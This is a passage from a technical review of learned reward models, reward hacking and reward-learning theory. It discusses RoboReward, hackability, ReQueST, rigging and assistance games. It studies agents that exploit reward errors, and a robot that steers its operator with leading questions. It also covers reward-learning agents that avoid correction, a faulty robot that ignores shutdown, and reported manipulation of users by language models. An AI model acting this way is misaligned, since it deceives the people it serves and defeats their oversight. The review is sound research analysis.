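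Even if the policy finds no trick that fools the judge, judging can get harder as the policy improves, because the remaining failures look more like successes. Gupta and Joshi report that one model-based checker rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. The experiment compared different models instead of following one through training, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens during training.

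### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that follow a written walkthrough one instruction at a time. The reward models use CLIP, a network that converts images and text into vectors. The reward is higher when the vectors for the agent's behaviour and the instruction point in more similar directions. They fine-tuned CLIP on expert play, then added its rewards to the sparse rewards of three environments.

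The table gives the results for Pixl2R, a version that looks only at the latest frame. The scores combine success rates on many subtasks, and higher is better. The exploration bonus rewards the agent for making unfamiliar observations.

| Additional reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
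| Pixl2R and bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents did worse with the learned reward than with no additional reward, and the learned reward cancelled most of the benefit of exploration. A version that takes several frames as input had similar problems. The Crafter reward models had a precision of about 98 per cent on recordings held out from training, but those recordings came from experts, and the agents did things that no expert would do. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

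The errors were also systematic. Huang and colleagues played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, and cut off the second half of two-part tasks. The reward models still gave high scores to these mismatched recordings and instructions. Such errors may not explain all of the damage in Crafter, however. The walkthrough was a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond, with no advice on what to do when a zombie attacked, so following it may have hurt the agents even when the rewards were correct.

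Huang and colleagues wrote simulated reward models for the first three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge to isolate the effect of false positives. These models used the game's record of the agent's position. All the agents in the next table also had an exploration bonus. The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward during training.

| Simulated reward | Learning score | Runs that reached the exit |
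|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for steps in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

When agents were also rewarded near targets, an agent could fall off a cliff and still land close enough to earn a reward. When rewards could be earned in any order, agents kept walking to the exit door without first collecting the key that opens it. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no simulated reward as a case in which every success is a false negative. Because this agent did much better than the agents with false positives, they conclude that false positives are more harmful than false negatives.

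That comparison depends on the exploration bonus. Without the bonus, an agent with no simulated reward never reached the exit, while one with correct rewards always did. So the result supports a cautious judge when the agent has another signal to learn from, because missing rewards then do little harm. When the learned reward is the only signal, a judge can be too cautious, since an agent learns nothing if the judge rejects every success.

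Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that treats the learned reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. A known guaranteed limit on the agent's loss still holds when the reward is an underestimate, but an overestimate can break the conditions for that guarantee. The argument doesn't prove that every false positive does more harm than every false negative.

### How well does one reward model serve unfamiliar goals?

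A goal-conditioned agent needs a reward model that can recognise failure for many instructions, but most robot datasets contain only successful demonstrations. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues created failed examples from these demonstrations in two ways. The first method keeps the video but replaces the instruction with one the robot did not fulfil, which is the reverse of hindsight relabelling. A vision-language model describes the video, language models propose instructions that it satisfies only partly or not at all, and a final check removes invalid examples. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be relabelled as a failed attempt to clean the pot. The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short.

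Every example has a progress score, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for meeting every requirement. Lee and colleagues added real attempts by robot policies, which people had already scored, bringing the total to about 45,000 training examples. They used different task descriptions for training and testing, and people checked every test example. They fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

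Of the 22 models compared, the larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, and the weakest model had an error of 1.61. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh with 0.91. Errors also varied widely between datasets. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one to 1.37 on another, and the larger RoboReward model had an error of 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel.

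The artificial failures mainly helped the model generalise. When the smaller RoboReward model was trained without them, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, although its error on the real policy attempts stayed at about 0.80. Those attempts all came from one type of robot, so learning from that robot's failures did not teach the model to recognise failures elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. In simulation, they trained policies on three tasks with reward models of different quality, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's final performance. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

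| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

This is good evidence that one reward model can be useful for new instructions, but weaker evidence that it can be useful for new robots, since the training data included thousands of episodes with the same type of arm. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, found a general-purpose vision-language model too inaccurate for their five kinds of task, which included erasing a whiteboard and scooping peanuts, so they fine-tuned it on labelled attempts by their robot. An operator with unusual goals may have to do the same.

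The correlation of 0.83 seems to conflict with the other evidence. Huang and colleagues' most precise reward models produced poor agents, and Gupta and Joshi describe a much more accurate answer checker that improved a language model by only 0.8 points when used as a reward. The results may differ because the policies had different amounts of freedom. Lee and colleagues used a method that leaves a pretrained policy's parameters unchanged and adjusts only the random input from which it generates actions. The robot could therefore select from movements the policy could already produce, which probably gave it fewer ways to exploit errors in the reward than an agent learning from scratch would have.

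The measure of accuracy may matter too, because average error treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Suppose two models score 100 episodes on a scale from 1 to 5. One gives 10 complete failures a score of 5, the other gives 10 perfect successes a score of 1, and both score the remaining episodes correctly. Both have an average error of 0.4, but a policy can exploit only the first model's errors. A benchmark would be more informative for training if it also reported overestimates and underestimates separately, for each kind of goal and on the trained policy's own attempts.

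### What does the theory of reward hacking rule out?

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a learned reward could be safe to optimise even if it isn't perfect. Let J_true(π) and J_learned(π) be a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. The rewards are "hackable" for a given environment and set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_learned(π) < J_learned(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

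Moving from π to π′ would then look like an improvement while making the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the learned reward omits only the kitchen, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the learned and true rewards are unhackable, because the omitted room can at most cancel out a 1-point difference in learned reward. If the learned reward omits the bedroom as well, they are hackable. Cleaning only the attic then has a higher learned value than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but a lower true value (1 versus 2).

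If the robot can choose its actions with any probability, even the first case is hackable. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else has a value of 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and the kitchen every time has a learned value of 0.4 but a true value of 1.4, so switching from it to the first policy raises the learned value and lowers the true one.

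Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every small variation in action probabilities around some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them treats every policy as equally good. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem.

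With many goals, a learned reward can be hackable just because of errors in scale, which preferences don't rule out. Suppose the reward ranks all attempts correctly within each goal but gives double reward for success on the tape instruction. One policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time with the container and 60 per cent with the tape, for a true average of 55 per cent. Another succeeds 20 and 80 per cent of the time, for a true average of 50 per cent. Under the learned reward, their averages are 85 and 90, so training would favour the worse policy.

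The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so it does not directly cover a judge that scores a whole video. The definition also counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to reach it. A hackable reward can therefore still produce a good policy, as RoboReward did. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which training on deliberately flawed rewards led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

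The theorem also does not rule out safety for a limited set of policies. For any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, some imperfect but informative reward is unhackable. A learned reward may not be one of these, but limiting the policies or the amount of optimisation makes safety possible. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating a learned reward as a way to train a policy in a controlled setting, and testing the policy separately before anyone uses it.

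### Demanding more confidence

The simplest remedy is to give a reward only when the judge is more confident. This usually misses some real successes, but it can be worthwhile. In the opening example, suppose a stricter threshold reduces the share of failures rewarded from 5 to 1 per cent, and the share of successes rewarded from 90 to 60 per cent. Precision still doubles, from 27 to 55 per cent.

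Guo and colleagues used this approach to improve a robot policy. They ran the policy on a real robot and in a learned video model that predicted the camera images, then trained it on the successful attempts. A vision-language model classified the attempts in the video model as successes or failures. When prompted for a plain yes or no on 40 attempts, it misclassified 8 of the 18 failures and 7 of the 22 successes. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced the false positives.

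After two rounds, the average success rate rose from 46 to 87 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a policy trained only on real successes. This comparison measures the benefit of imagined practice; the threshold was not tested separately. The judge's approvals were also more reliable because the policy already succeeded fairly often at the start. With the error rates from the plain yes-or-no question, about 57 per cent of approved attempts would be real successes at a success rate of 46 per cent, compared with 3 per cent at a success rate of 2 per cent.

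When a policy practices in a video model instead of the real world, the video model's errors can produce false positives even if success is judged perfectly. Guo and colleagues took 20 interactions in which the real robot had failed and replayed the actions in a video model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations. The model predicted success in 11 of them. Adding the policy's own attempts to the video model's training data reduced that number to 1.

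Huang and colleagues also used a threshold, and let the agent earn the reward for each instruction only once. From that reward they subtracted the share of time steps at which the previous policy had exceeded the threshold for that instruction, so that rewards that come too easily count for less. Combined with the exploration bonus, this raised Pixl2R's score in Montezuma's Revenge to 0.267, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. In Minigrid the combination scored 57.7, against 55.5 for the bonus alone, but in Crafter it scored lower than the bonus alone, with 11.0 against 19.7.

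The method's threshold is set so that 90 per cent of known successes exceed it, which limits false negatives but does not guarantee that failures fall below it. The subtraction also lowers the reward for real successes that happen often, and it made results worse in Crafter, where the agent has to drink repeatedly to survive.

A threshold works only if the judge assigns lower confidence to failures than to successes. Raising it would remove many borderline mistakes. But if the container is hidden behind the bowl and the judge assigns very high confidence to it being inside, a higher threshold keeps that mistake and removes some real successes.

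### Searching for errors before the agent finds them

Another remedy is to look for the judge's confident mistakes and correct them. Singh and colleagues did this by asking a person about the highest-scoring states that their robot had visited. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search among imagined states instead, so the agent need not make the mistake first. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

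1. Collect experience without a task, and train a model that predicts which states and transitions are plausible.
2. Use that model to construct trajectories that would be informative for a person to judge.
3. Ask the person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain several reward models on all the labels, and return to step 2.
5. When the person is satisfied, let an agent plan with the learned reward.

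Step 2 finds the trajectory τ that maximises

U(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) measures how plausible the trajectory is, λ sets the importance of plausibility, and U(τ) measures how useful the person's answer might be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of U. One is the predicted reward, which turns up false positives because it finds whatever the reward model likes best. The others look for low predicted reward, disagreement between the reward models, and behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled.

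One test of ReQueST used a navigation task with a goal region and a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. Reward models trained on real experience never learned about the trap, and agents using them never completed the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, rarely classified a bad state as good, and produced an agent that avoided the trap. ReQueST also did better than the alternatives in a car-racing game with image observations.

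The navigation task favoured imagined states by design, since the agent could hardly reach the trap during training. A program also supplied all the labels from the true reward, whereas people would make mistakes, especially on strange images. In the racing game, ReQueST worked best when it kept its trajectories fully consistent with the learned model, since unrealistic ones are hard to interpret. A person would also struggle to correct the claw's trick from a picture in which the claw seems to hold the ball. A goal-conditioned version would have to search for errors under many instructions, each open to different tricks.

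Experiments with language models give some idea of how complete such a search can be. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge fine-tuned on answers that had fooled it. Fine-tuning cut the average number of false positives during policy training from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search still found answers that fooled the improved judges between 9 and 31 per cent of the time. A policy that trains for longer may therefore find errors that one round of searching missed.

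### Lowering the reward when models disagree

ReQueST uses disagreement between reward models only to choose its questions. An uncertainty-aware reward would also use it during training, for example by giving the agent

average score − κ × (standard deviation of the scores)

where κ sets the penalty for disagreement. If five models score an attempt at 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the reward stays at 0.8. If their scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is still 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.4, so with κ = 1 the reward falls to 0.4. The agent then has less reason to seek out behaviour that only some of the models mistake for success.

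The benefit of combining reward models depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each recognise 90 per cent of successes and pass 5 per cent of failures, and the agent earns a reward only if both approve. If their errors are independent, both pass the same failure 0.25 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of attempts succeed, this raises precision from 27 to 87 per cent. If the judges always make the same errors, precision stays at 27 per cent. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

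Disagreement among the reward models is also unreliable early in training. Reddy and colleagues added their search for unfamiliar behaviour partly because neural networks' uncertainty estimates are poor when there are few labels. Penalising uncertainty can also hinder learning of new goals, because the first real success at an unfamiliar instruction may be an attempt on which the models disagree.

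Combining models cannot correct an error they all share, so some rewards have to come from a more reliable source. Egashira and colleagues tested how often this is necessary by replacing their flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every 10 steps was enough for the policy to improve after a delay instead of plateauing permanently. Preventing the worst collapse required using it every 2 steps, and even then the policy kept using the trick.

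## Can an agent's own behaviour distort what it learns about its goal?

A flawed reward model can mislead a policy even if the model never changes. An agent that is still learning the reward while trying to earn it faces another problem, because its actions affect the evidence about its goal. If the agent asks someone what they want and some answers are easier to satisfy than others, it may earn more reward by influencing the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this can happen.

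### Steering the answer

Suppose an operator waves at the table and tells the robot to "put that in the bowl". The operator is equally likely to mean the green container (goal A) or the tape (goal B). When the robot tries, it gets the container into the bowl 40 per cent of the time and the tape 90 per cent of the time. It receives a reward of 1 for putting the intended object in the bowl and 0 for putting the wrong one in.

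The robot can ask the operator "Which one do you mean?" and get a truthful answer. It can also ask "The tape, right?", and the busy operator will always say yes. Either way, the robot adopts the goal that the answer indicates and scores itself on that goal.

| Robot's choice | Goal it adopts | Value by its own score | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask, goes for the tape | undecided | 0.45 | 0.45 |
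| Asks the neutral question | the one the operator meant | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Asks the leading question | always the tape | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The neutral question gives an expected score of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. The leading question raises the robot's own score to 0.9, but the operator wanted the tape only half the time. The operator's expected score is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the same as if the robot had guessed.

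Any phrasing that makes the operator more likely to answer "the tape" raises the robot's expected score, even if it doesn't guarantee that answer. If the operator gives that answer with probability q, the expected score is 0.4 (1 − q) + 0.9 q = 0.4 + 0.5 q, which increases with q.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studied language models trained on simulated user feedback. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning may produce manipulation aimed at users whose feedback a model can game, even if they are only a very small fraction of all users.

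### Two conditions on learning a reward

Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues define a reward-learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) after each complete history. The agent maximises

V(π) = E_{h ~ π} [ Σ_R P(R | h) R(h) ]

The policy π affects this value in two ways, by changing what happens and by changing which reward function scores it.

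A process is unriggable if the expected learned reward function,

E_{h ~ π} [ Σ_R P(R | h) R ]

is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. This is an average of reward functions, so a good policy can still earn a higher score than a bad one. The neutral question gives an average of ½ R_A + ½ R_B, while the leading question gives R_B. The robot's choice of question changes the average, so the process is riggable.

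A process is uninfluenceable if learning only reveals facts about the environment. Let μ be a possible environment, including what the operator means. There must then be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Under this condition, the agent can choose which evidence to collect, but it can't change which reward is correct in its environment. The leading question violates the condition too. The operator says yes whatever they meant, so the probability of the tape goal should stay at ½ instead of rising to 1.

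Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Averaging the last equation over the histories that a policy produces gives

E_{h ~ π} [ P(R | h) ] = Σ_μ P(R | μ) E_{h ~ π} [ P(μ | h) ] = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ)

The second step holds because the average of an agent's later beliefs, over the evidence it might see, equals its current belief. The final expression doesn't contain π.

### An unriggable process can still go wrong

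The converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The classification depends on how the parents answer:

- If they always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each independently gives either answer with equal probability, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child can't make "banker" more likely, but when the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides its career.
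- If the mother always answers "banker" and the father always answers "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child picks its own reward.

An agent can exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is ½ either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses on purpose.

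Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected learned reward after every history. The counterpart may need a larger set of possible environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. It contains enough environments that a reward can be assigned to each one to make the averages match those of the original process.

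In the example where the parents answer independently, one counterpart assigns the reward 1.5 R_banker − 0.5 R_doctor if both would answer "banker", 1.5 R_doctor − 0.5 R_banker if both would answer "doctor", and 0.5 R_banker + 0.5 R_doctor if they would disagree. After one parent answers "banker", the child doesn't know whether the other would agree, and the average of the rewards for those two possibilities is R_banker.

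This theorem offers less protection than it may appear to, because the two processes have the same expected reward and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The chess agent would still deliberately lose the game under the counterpart process.

### A choice that is worse under every reward

A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the mother always answers "banker" and the father always answers "doctor". The agent gets 10 under the banker reward and 1 under the doctor reward, but asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under either reward.

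| Choice | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Reward the child adopts | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the mother is worse in both reward columns, but the child still asks her because a reward of 9 is higher than a reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an optimal agent never makes this kind of sacrifice if the learning process is unriggable. They also proved that, for any riggable process, the candidate reward functions can be replaced with others that would lead an optimal agent to make such a sacrifice.

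They then trained agents with Q-learning in a small grid world. Money is worth 10 under the banker reward, a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each step costs 0.1. The father is closer to the start than the mother. An agent that asks nobody keeps equal weight on the two rewards. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with one that always used the reward the mother would name.

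| Parents' answers | Standard agent's policy | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | asks the father, follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | asks the father, follows the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

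In the first row, the agent can predict the mother's answer but makes a pointless trip to hear it, because only the actual answer changes its reward. In the second row, it avoids both parents, because any answer would replace its half share of the banker reward with the doctor reward. Ordinary Q-learning can find both strategies, at least in these toy problems.

### When would relabelling count as rigging?

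Hindsight relabelling also lets behaviour determine a goal, but this is not rigging as long as success is measured on the commanded goal g. The learning process then assigns the reward R_g probability 1 after every history, so the expected learned reward is R_g under every policy. The robot may learn to handle tape from a copy relabelled with the tape instruction, but that copy does not add to its score for the container.

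The robot could rig its reward if it could choose the goal for which it finally gets credit. If an episode were scored on the achieved goal m(s_T) instead of the commanded one, the learned reward would depend on where the policy ended up. A robot told to move the container could move the tape and count that as a success. It could also stand still, since leaving every object in place is an achieved goal too. An evaluation that counted relabelled episodes as successes would give either policy a perfect score.

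A learned reward can blur this distinction. Suppose a describer gives the label "put that in the bowl" to the attempt with the tape, and the learner adds the attempt to the success examples for that instruction. The robot's behaviour has changed what counts as success. Training only the policy on relabelled episodes avoids this.

Even when behaviour can change the reward, the agent may have no incentive to change it. AGILE's classifier shifts as the agent improves, because it is trained on the agent's successes as if they were failures, but each policy update maximises only the current reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines when this incentive arises, using a simulated agent that should collect diamonds but is at first rewarded for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward. An agent that anticipates this correction but judges plans by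 its current reward will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, whereas one that ignores future changes to its reward has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

The paper suggests that off-policy methods such as Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes. That doesn't help with the leading question, because the question, the answer and the resulting score all fall within one episode. Q-learning can learn that asking the leading question raises the score, just as it learned which parent to ask.

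### Learning what the operator would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope. The agent can't affect a reward that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write it first. Doing so gains the agent nothing if the instruction instead refers to the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on.

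The general method chooses a default policy π_0 and defines the correct reward in each environment as the one that the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | μ) = E_{h ~ π_0 in μ} [ P(R | h) ]

The robot's π_0 could be to ask the neutral question. The operator's "yes" to the leading question then doesn't show how they would have answered the neutral one, so the robot remains undecided and expects only 0.45. Asking the neutral question is worth 0.65, so the robot now has a reason to ask it.

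The robot has to predict the operator's answer to a question it may never ask, and someone has to choose a suitable default policy π_0. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the agent may also ignore a real correction if the operator wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a great deal in advance.

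### The reply from assistance games

Assistance games avoid rigging by treating the reward as a fixed fact about a person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions. The parameter θ describes what the person wants. It never changes, and only the person observes it. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates its beliefs from what the person does.

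In this game, the robot is rewarded for achieving what the operator wanted. If it knows the operator would say yes to "The tape, right?" whatever they wanted, it learns nothing from the answer, so it prefers the neutral question.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, the person can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and each staple 0.48. A person acting alone would make two paperclips. If the robot initially considered all preferences equally likely, it would infer from this a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. The person could instead make one of each to signal near-indifference. They would lose 0.04 on their own items, but the robot could respond with 50 of each, worth 50.

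Until recently, researchers had tested this approach only in simple settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled it in *AssistanceZero* to an environment with about 10^400 possible reward parameters. They argue that the approach removes incentives for deception that arise in training from human feedback.

### What if the assistant's model of the person is wrong?

The robot can discount the answer to a leading question only if it knows the question is leading. If it wrongly expects a truthful answer to both questions, it values each at 0.65 and has no reason to prefer the neutral one. If it then asks the leading question, the operator gets 0.45. More experience won't necessarily correct this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that θ is never observed, so the designer must specify how the person's behaviour depends on it. The usual assumption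 of noisy rationality does not describe data the agent has tampered with. Even with a correct model, the agent might seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example where a programming error is enough to make a robot ignore correction. The robot chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes the robot value the second action at 2 + 52θ. A faulty robot always takes the second action, whatever the person recommends and whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the outcome is worth −50 to the person. These cases lower the expected value by 2.5, which makes it negative because no outcome is worth more than 2.

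The faulty robot also ignores an instruction to shut down. Hard-coding obedience to that instruction raises the achievable value to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid states where the instruction is available.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even a correct model may leave the goal uncertain when an action is optimal under two goals. Suppose a person either wants the container in the bowl or just wants it off the table, in which case a shelf is just as good and they are equally likely to choose either. If the two goals start out equally likely and the person puts the container in the bowl, the probability that they wanted it there rises only to 1 / (1 + ½), or two thirds. A person trying to teach could always use the shelf when they only wanted the table cleared, so that choosing the bowl would show they wanted the container there.

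An assistant that shares a person's reward can still have a reason to manipulate what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) found that if the person acts only for immediate reward, the assistant's best response can include interfering with their observations to learn their preferences. This incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or can communicate their preferences directly.

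### What if the person's preferences change?

The deeper objection is that θ may not be fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this exposure at −100, but at +100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

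A fixed θ removes the incentive in this case because it scores every step by Bob's initial preferences. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. A fixed reward can also favour changing the person. For example, Derek most wants to be a poet, so a system that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, although he would then hate it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose which preferences count. Each either risked rewarding undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

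This matters more for an assistant that works with someone for months than for a robot with a short task, since the robot's operator probably won't change their mind about the tape within a minute.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies assistance games in which the person's preference can differ in every round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward over many rounds is at least about 63 per cent of that of the best fixed pair of policies. It also shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

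The guarantee fails if preferences can respond to what the players have done. In a game with three possible preferences and two signals for communicating them, an adversary who picks each preference after studying past play can keep the players from succeeding more than half the time. The best fixed pair of policies would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time, and longer learning can't close this gap. Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat an assistant, so the loss in practice could be much smaller.
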